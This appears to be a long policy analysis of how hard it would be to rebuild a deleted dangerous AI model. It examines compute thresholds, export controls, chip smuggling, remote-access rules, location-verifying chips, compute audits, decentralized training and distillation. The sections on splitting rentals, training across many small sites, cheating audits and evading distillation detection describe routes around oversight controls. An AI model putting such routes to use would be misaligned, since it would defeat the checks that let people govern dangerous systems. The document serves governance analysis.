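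Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half would have been possible with no more total operations than were used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls probably don't slow it much in rival countries either.

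Some innovations matter more than others, but a count treats them all equally. Gundlach's team found that the two most important were the transformer and the Chinchilla laws. The transformer could easily have been developed under either cap. The Chinchilla laws came from a series of very large training runs, according to Byrnes, so a strict cap would probably have delayed them. They would also have been of little use to people who couldn't train large models.

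Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, and many ideas need further testing at a larger scale before anyone trusts them. Barnett's figures omit both, so the true amount of compute used was higher. But researchers with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones sooner. They might also have looked for methods that suit small models, which are the most useful kind for a hidden project. The list leaves out post-training and everything the leading companies have kept secret.

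A cap on compute may become more effective with time. Among innovations whose experiments took a significant amount of compute, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If this continues, experiments for the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. The compute limits in MIRI's draft agreement could then hinder a good deal of this work even without the agreement's ban on research. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it. Barnett himself thinks that compute caps would slow progress in methods only if combined with legal restrictions.

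### Access and performance effects

Better methods help the original developer as well as the person trying to copy it. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of hardware. Those operations yield a performance of p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the methods. Both functions improve over time, with two results:

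- The access effect: reaching a fixed performance takes a smaller investment, so more people can do it.
- The performance effect: a fixed investment yields a higher performance, so everyone who keeps spending gets a better model.

Suppose a laboratory can use 10²⁶ operations to train a model and a small company can use 10²⁴. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, and both have those methods, the small company can match the laboratory's present model after 4.2 years. By then the laboratory, using the same amount of compute, can train a model that would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods. The small company is still just as far behind, but it can now build a model with whatever dangerous abilities the laboratory's earlier model had.

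Large developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, so their lead can grow even as older abilities spread. Anthropic's unreleased models give an idea of how far ahead a leader can be. 机器之心 reported that the strongest of them scored 186.3 on the company's index in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model.

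Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the models of the largest developers, who can warn others and use their stronger models to prepare defences before the abilities spread. Toner calls the time before they spread the adaptation buffer. It helps less in fields where attack is much easier than defence. The largest developers' lead also matters less once extra performance stops being useful. For example, a model that can guide someone through making a dangerous virus is still dangerous when a better model exists.

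The performance effect benefits only developers who keep building strong models. If a laboratory deletes a dangerous model and stops building strong ones, the access effect still helps the developers behind it, while the laboratory gradually loses the lead that would have helped it defend against them.

### Anthropic's disclosure

These calculations start from the compute used to train a leading model, which outsiders usually have to guess. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that the guesses for its own models had been too high. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer. According to backslashN, the figure includes post-training, so it would cover any large reinforcement-learning stage.

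Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in methods, which he credits with most of the recent growth in ability. According to a summary by 机器之心, he also says that as AI makes research more productive, a developer that doesn't limit its own pace might stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That would weaken any law that uses this number as its threshold. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all use it.

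The disclosure shortens the wait for a rebuild. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, he roughly halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. If a model took a third of the compute people assumed, followers reach it a year earlier if the compute needed falls threefold a year, about seven months earlier if it falls sixfold, and about three months earlier if it falls sixtyfold.

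It may also mean that some estimates of the rate itself are too high. The MIRI post left out many closed models because nobody had good compute figures for them. The post acknowledges that o1 might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, in which case the line for that level would start lower and fall less steeply. If efficient closed models often came first, part of the apparent rapid catch-up is followers learning to do what the leaders could already do. The reader who criticised the post, however, expected that leaving out closed models would usually make the estimate too low.

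The commenter backslashN thought the news undermined Plan A's reliance on inspecting large clusters. Another commenter thought it meant that a hidden project would be easier than the planners had assumed, so the pause they want could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. The news covers only "most" of the Claude models, and he suspects that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶, and methods have since become about three times as efficient, as he estimates, repeating it now would take about 10²⁶. A hidden project would still have to find tens of thousands of chips, or use fewer and wait much longer.

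## Whether large amounts of compute can be located and denied

Tens of thousands of AI chips are hard to buy, house or power without anyone noticing. Their supply is also more concentrated than that of anything else needed for a rebuild. Nvidia and a few other companies design the best chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

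Electricity use also reveals large clusters. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, for chips equal in peak speed to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a cluster of 29,000 would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as a town of some 25,000 American homes. But 290 would need only a third of a megawatt, which many commercial buildings use, and eight would need about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

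The number of chips to keep track of is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes for Google, enough for almost 70 clusters of 29,000. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. Losing track of one in a thousand of those would mean losing 20,000, compared with a few hundred when the world had only a few hundred thousand chips.

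### Laws with a compute threshold

California and the European Union have both set thresholds for training compute in law. Developers are allowed to exceed them but take on extra duties if they do.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a model, and tell the state about serious incidents. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, it also covers catastrophic risks from models that companies use only internally, protects whistleblowers, and sets fines for companies that break their published commitments.

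The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (partly by having people try to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can restrict the sale of a model in Europe, but the Act does not ban training above the threshold.

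*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) treats a compute threshold as a way to pick out the models that deserve reporting and testing, mainly because compute roughly tracks performance, apart from occasional surprising leaps. Compute is also easy to estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test, because the developer has to reserve the chips in advance. But as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges, some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and some trained with a lot may be harmless. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) objects that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities, an assumption that recent events have undermined. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by counting the compute used in post-training.

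In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended a lower threshold, covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the change in December, after the company disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some very capable models, and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

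Lowering the compute threshold tenfold helps for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, that ability stays above the threshold for about two more years, or one year if the compute needed falls tenfold a year. Anthropic accepts in its framework that the law may eventually need a threshold based on abilities instead.

The financial conditions spare small companies from paperwork, but they also exempt many possible rebuilders. Someone with no revenue could perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days by renting about 2,900 H100s for roughly $14 million, far less than $1 billion. Threshold laws are therefore useful for finding out what large, law-abiding companies are training. They would not stop those companies from repeating a dangerous run, and a criminal group or a hidden government project would not report.

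### Export controls on chips

American export controls restrict the chips themselves. A seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The rules also reach chips made abroad with American technology, which is why they apply to a chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia. The restrictions have changed direction several times:

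| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips going to China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the controls and extends them to more chips |
| April 2025 | BIS also restricts the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules; it relents in July, but China then restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case |
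| May 2026 | BIS states that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries |

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell chips like the H200 to China and began reviewing some of them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions for this review, which include proof that American customers have enough chips and testing by an independent American laboratory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. The H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so a million would be enough for 34 clusters of 29,000. A control that lets this many chips through can still slow Chinese companies that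 want more, but it cannot prevent a single run of 10²⁶ operations.

In May 2025, the US government said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reports that this raised doubts about whether Chinese companies could get advanced Nvidia chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) answered that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents was older than the abandoned rule and still applied.

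### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, giving more weight to the first. For the first, the researchers counted chips leaving legitimate suppliers. They added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it by assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of grey-market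 dealers by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000.

The two largest cases account for most of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. The courts have not settled most of these allegations. The share of smuggling that investigators detect is also very uncertain, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

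Trade figures published since then also suggest large flows, though they are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026) noted that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), found that China reports importing 75 times the value of Taiwanese servers that Taiwan reports sending there. Part of this gap arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it first went. The figures also include servers without AI chips, but the average price of servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia was $350,000 to $450,000, which points to AI servers.

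SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is twice Epoch AI's middle estimate but within its range. SemiAnalysis's figure is newer and also includes most of 2026.

For a rebuild, the size of each delivery matters as well as the total. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. An order of 300 is enough for 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that universities and research institutions in China had probably obtained restricted Nvidia chips directly. Such buyers are far too small for a power bill or a satellite photograph to reveal them.

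Export controls have done more to limit China's total compute than to stop any particular training run. If 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of China's compute, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone. That scarcity probably makes it harder for Chinese companies to run many experiments and serve many users. But the legal and Chinese-made chips alone would fill more than 40 clusters of 29,000, so if the Chinese government wanted to reproduce a leading American model, it would have enough chips for the final training run.

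### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting them in a foreign data centre, sending its data and code over the internet, and downloading the finished weights. This was generally legal until November 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping these rentals in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that Moonshot was looking for more Nvidia chips at European cloud companies.

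A government can keep someone from renting large amounts of compute only if the companies renting out chips know who their customers are. Banks already have to identify the people behind an account, and a cloud provider could do the same before renting out a thousand chips. It could also estimate the size of a training run from how many chips the customer used and for how long. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use compute, or how they get around existing rules.

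The January rule on H200s already included some checks. Exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. They must also confirm that the data centre identifies its customers and limits the transfer of model weights. These conditions apply only to chips sold under that policy. The House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover rentals directly, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

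BIS then acted without waiting for the bill, issuing a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers later.

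"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese company may therefore still rent about 760 H100s from a data centre without triggering the new requirement. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about four months and perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year, but they would need a decade for 10²⁶. The rule is far stricter than the threshold laws, though it still leaves room for a modest training run:

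| Limit | Size in H100 chips | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: 10²⁶ operations | about 29,000 for 100 days | The developer publishes safety plans and reports incidents |
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | about 2,900 for 100 days | The developer notifies the Commission and tests the model |
| US remote-access rule: 12 million TPP | about 760 at any one time | Supplying chips for Chinese customers requires a licence |
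| MIRI's draft agreement (proposed) | 16 | The owner registers the cluster |

To prevent companies from dividing their work among data centres, BIS adds up the compute in "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. This should catch one provider with several connected buildings. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated providers and connects them over the internet. The providers might not know that the customer is also renting from the others.

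The rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It has already disrupted business in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related data centres.

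The rule's effect on Chinese laboratories is still mostly a forecast. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. The rule could delay it until early 2027 or later, but one source said the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. A shortage of chips can also push a developer to find more efficient methods. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size.

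Even if Moonshot's expectation is right, the rule would only delay a rebuild by a company that depends heavily on foreign data centres. The restrictions also target certain countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The rule does not target a dangerous group in India, Brazil or California, and only a general duty on cloud companies to check their customers would reveal such a group.

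### Chips that report their location or limit their use

Instead of relying on sellers' paperwork, a government could require chips to show where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

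maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because a congested network can delay the response of a nearby chip. This method therefore needs trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, and a chip that never responds might be smuggled, broken or not yet unpacked.

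By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Installing it is optional, so a smuggler would leave it off. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

Even a perfect location check addresses only smuggling. It can confirm that a rented chip is in Malaysia without showing who is using it.

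Usage limits would go further. Chips that need regular licence renewals, which MIRI's researchers also mention, would eventually become useless to a smuggler. Another design would let a chip accept fast connections only to a fixed group of other chips. A company could still run finished models on these chips, but it could not combine thousands of them into a training cluster. These limits remain proposals for AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the tools it surveys as "hypothetical and speculative", and warns that hardware for monitoring large developers could also be used to spy on people with legitimate work.

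In 2021 Nvidia sold ordinary graphics cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and ran it at about half speed, to leave more cards for gamers. Weeks after the first ones went on sale, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 outsiders had found a way to disable it on most of the affected cards. Engineers could make a limit on an AI chip harder to disable, but a state that wanted a training cluster would also put far more effort into disabling it than cryptocurrency miners did.

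China and the American chipmaker Nvidia both object to building remote controls into chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, after American politicians had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have any, because attackers could exploit them. Buyers who fear that the American government might turn off their data centres have another reason to choose Chinese chips.

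New chip features also do not affect most hardware already sold, unless its owners install new software. Even if every new chip had compulsory limits from tomorrow, millions of H100-equivalents would remain without them for years.

### Auditing what a company does with its chips

Leading laboratories own or rent their chips legally, so finding the chips doesn't reveal whether someone is using them to rebuild a dangerous model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check, meant for companies that have promised to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In its example, such research falls from about two thirds of a company's compute to 20 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

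The method has four steps:

1. The company records every job that its chips do. For a research job, the record includes who owns it, the type of chips, the hours, the code and the datasets. For a job that runs a finished model, it includes the model, the account that used it and the number of tokens.
2. The company converts all chip-hours into a common unit. People and AI models then sort the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that couldn't, and estimate how much hardware stood idle.
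3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as harmless.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

Retraining a deleted model would be hard to hide in such records, because it would take weeks, use thousands of chips and probably reuse much of the same code and data. The auditor could compare new jobs with the old ones if the company had kept a secure record of how it trained the deleted model.

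Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. The company might do the work on unreported chips, for example through a partner, or describe research on stronger models as safety work. Misreporting could also happen without deliberate lying, since employees would have an incentive to interpret unclear cases generously. If customers pay for their conversations not to be stored, the auditor could see how many tokens they used but not what for.

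Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies try hard to cheat, but this is an estimate for a proposed system. At a large laboratory, 6 percent is still a lot of hardware. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the error is a share of all compute, at least 60,000 of them could escape the audit, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days. The totals alone would be enough to confirm that a company had cut its research by two thirds, but the auditor would have to examine individual jobs to rule out one forbidden run.

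Audits also work only on companies that take part, such as a laboratory that has deleted a model and wants to prove that it isn't rebuilding that model, or one whose government compels it to show its records. Auditors can't see a hidden project's records, if it keeps any.

### Compute outside the leading laboratories

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Even if the five developers with the most compute had half of them, the rest would be enough for 275 clusters of 29,000 H100-equivalents each.

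A government could find nearly all of the data centres that house this hardware, but an inspector who visited only the leading AI laboratories would not see what it was being used for. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute, and probably less than half of that went to its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Other chips belong to cloud companies and smaller AI developers.

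The use of chips can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from Elon Musk's xAI. At the speeds assumed so far, a data centre of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. A register of owners would not reveal such a run, so inspectors would need current information about who is renting the chips and what they are running.

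The leading laboratories may come to hold much of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. After five years, they would have about 80 percent. Monitoring would be simpler because most large clusters would serve two companies, but the remaining fifth would be about 50 times the world's total compute at the start.

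Missing chips are a bigger problem for an agreement that tries to count everything. Plan A's inspectors expect to miss 1.5 percent of chips. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, that would be 300,000, or about as much computing power as the Colossus 1 data center. The owners would still have to gather the chips and power them without being noticed, unless they could train a model across many sites.

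### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results before starting the next batch. For a model with 10 billion weights, at four bytes per weight, each exchange involves about 40 gigabytes. A good home internet connection of one gigabit per second would take more than five minutes to send that much, and the chips would sit idle during that time.

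In decentralized training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average what they have learned, which reduces the number of exchanges between them. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that eight groups of chips using a method called DiLoCo could train a small language model about as well as ordinary training did, while communicating 500 times less.

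Prime Intellect used a version of the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 servers on three continents took part, each with eight H100s. They exchanged results only every 100 steps and sent one byte per weight instead of four, which cut the traffic 400-fold. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time when the sites were spread across the world and 96 percent when all were in the United States, so the delays slowed training surprisingly little. However, the run took only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed.

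Later runs have been larger. Covenant-72B, which a project called Templar announced in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens sent to participants over the internet. Training it took about 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula. Its developers described it as the largest run of its kind at the time, but it used about a seventh as much compute as V3 and a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations.

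These runs were public, and anyone could have counted the participants. A secret run could use servers like INTELLECT-1's to avoid registration. Each had eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft agreement would require an owner to register. If the sites kept their chips as busy as INTELLECT-1's did, about 44 such servers could perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Performing 10²⁶ in the same time would take roughly 4,400 servers. A government might manage that with a great deal of effort. A small group would probably be noticed long before it had bought or rented that many, especially if it needed a different front company for each batch.

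Memory is a further obstacle, because in the simplest kind of decentralized training every site has to hold the entire model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, since the program stores extra numbers for adjusting each one. A 10-billion-weight model needs about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of V3 would need more than 10,000 gigabytes, or about 17 of these servers at each site. Builders can save memory by using lower precision, moving some of the numbers to slower memory or splitting the model between sites, but the last two options slow training down. Adding sites also usually means the model learns somewhat less from the same number of operations, because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

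Large companies have fewer of the problems that come with training over the public internet. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own fast network between them. A state with a few medium-sized sites and good private cables could do something similar, and each site would be less conspicuous than one large site.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many sites than pretraining, because most of the chips only generate attempts at tasks. They need an occasional copy of the latest weights and send back short pieces of text. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way on computers in many places, starting from an existing open-weight model. Someone rebuilding a system from such a model needs neither a large site nor very fast connections between small ones, so limits on cluster size would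 do little to stop that kind of work.

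## Whether existing models and data shorten the path

Someone rebuilding a dangerous AI system seldom has to train a model from scratch. Anyone can download a pretrained model, train it on the answers of a stronger commercial model, and collect much of the specialised data from public sources. These shortcuts reduce the compute needed, which weakens controls on chips.

### How one model learns from another

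Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". In its original form, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 6 percent, so the student learns both the right answer and the most likely wrong one. Companies that sell access to a model usually show customers only text, so outsiders use a cruder method. They send the teacher many questions, save the answers and fine-tune the student to imitate them. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

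AI companies routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Some companies also distil their competitors' models. According to Sokhansanj (2026) in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had done this to some extent with OpenAI's models.

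A small model can improve a lot by training on a stronger model's output. Guo's team at DeepSeek trained an open-weight model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1's help. It then scored 72.6 percent on the mathematics competition used to test R1. The same starting model reached only 47 percent when the team instead gave it a long run of reinforcement learning.

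But distillation cannot copy a whole model. Toner describes it as a way to speed up or skip some phases of development, mostly by generating training data. The developer still needs a pretrained model and the chips and staff to complete the remaining phases.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. By September the numbers were much larger, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies. It gives counts for five of them:

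| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are hard to compare. DeepSeek's traffic per day was about half of Alibaba's. SenseTime and MiniMax got their data through resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

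Fine-tuning datasets have typically held about a million prompts, according to Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, so Alibaba collected far more exchanges than it would need for fine-tuning alone. Some of the exchanges served other purposes. Z.ai had Claude grade answers and clean up data, and Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement-learning tasks and study network designs. A rebuilder with access to a strong model can therefore use it for engineering help as well as for training data.

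### How much distillation contributes

In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and lists their own innovation and other kinds of theft as reasons at least as important.

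Lambert, who works on open models, explains why the effect may be shrinking. Distilled answers are most useful early in post-training, when they give a model its first examples of how to reason or approach a new subject. The extensive filtering and reinforcement learning that follow now account for more of the final performance than they used to. Using the strongest models as graders throughout that stage would be too expensive. The best model is often not the best teacher, and developers of open models have struggled to make use of the strongest ones. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra likewise attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

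Model release dates cast doubt on parts of the agencies' account. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. The list may refer to later versions of V3, but distilling GPT-5 can't explain how DeepSeek first built a reasoning model. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert doubts that Fable had any effect on K3, and the two models were released less than two months apart.

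Sokhansanj makes a related point about DeepSeek, whose models were among China's best even though it accounted for only 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, against 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. This is reasonable evidence about DeepSeek's models up to early 2026, but weaker evidence about its next ones, since DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July.

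Chinese companies could still get good training examples if distillation were blocked. The Zyphra developer thinks that they distil mainly because it is cheaper, and that they could hire experts in China to write examples instead. Examples can also be stolen directly. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

Of Anthropic's claims, the most worrying for a rebuild is that distilling a leading model can help a student model reach dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. The likely reason is that general reasoning helps with nearly every task. Anthropic found this in its own experiments but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

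### The laboratories' interest in the matter

These claims come from companies with a financial interest. Only Anthropic can see its records, and rules against distillation would hinder its cheaper competitors. In a June letter to US lawmakers, the company wrote that distillation turns American investment into a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" and suggested penalties for Chinese laboratories.

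Sokhansanj replies that the leading laboratories themselves learned from published research, open-source software and the writing of millions of people, and should not get broad new rights to stop others from learning from their models. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) argues that American policy aims to keep the competitive order in line with American interests. In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects), Lambert supports stopping the break-ins but objects to the phrase "distillation attack", because it could give a bad name to a technique that academics and small companies depend on.

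The numbers could be true despite the commercial motive, and three competing companies reported the same kind of activity. Still, the motive is a good reason to have someone else measure the effect of distillation. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help.

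### What makes distillation harder

Companies can check who their customers are. Anthropic blocks users in China and asks users of suspicious accounts to prove their identity. But *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a large grey market in which resellers get around such checks and sell access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Their customers include students, programmers and hobbyists. The resellers keep prices low partly by selling records of their customers' conversations to AI developers, so the training data would exist even if no laboratory ran a campaign.

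Companies can also look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic has built programs that recognise extraction attempts, and it tries to identify accounts run by the same organisation so that it can ban them together. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Toner warns that stricter detection would also block more honest customers. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would be worse than a ban for an honest customer who was wrongly suspected, because the customer might not notice.

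Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of the model's stronger safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One company's precautions therefore protect its own model but may only send the distiller to other models.

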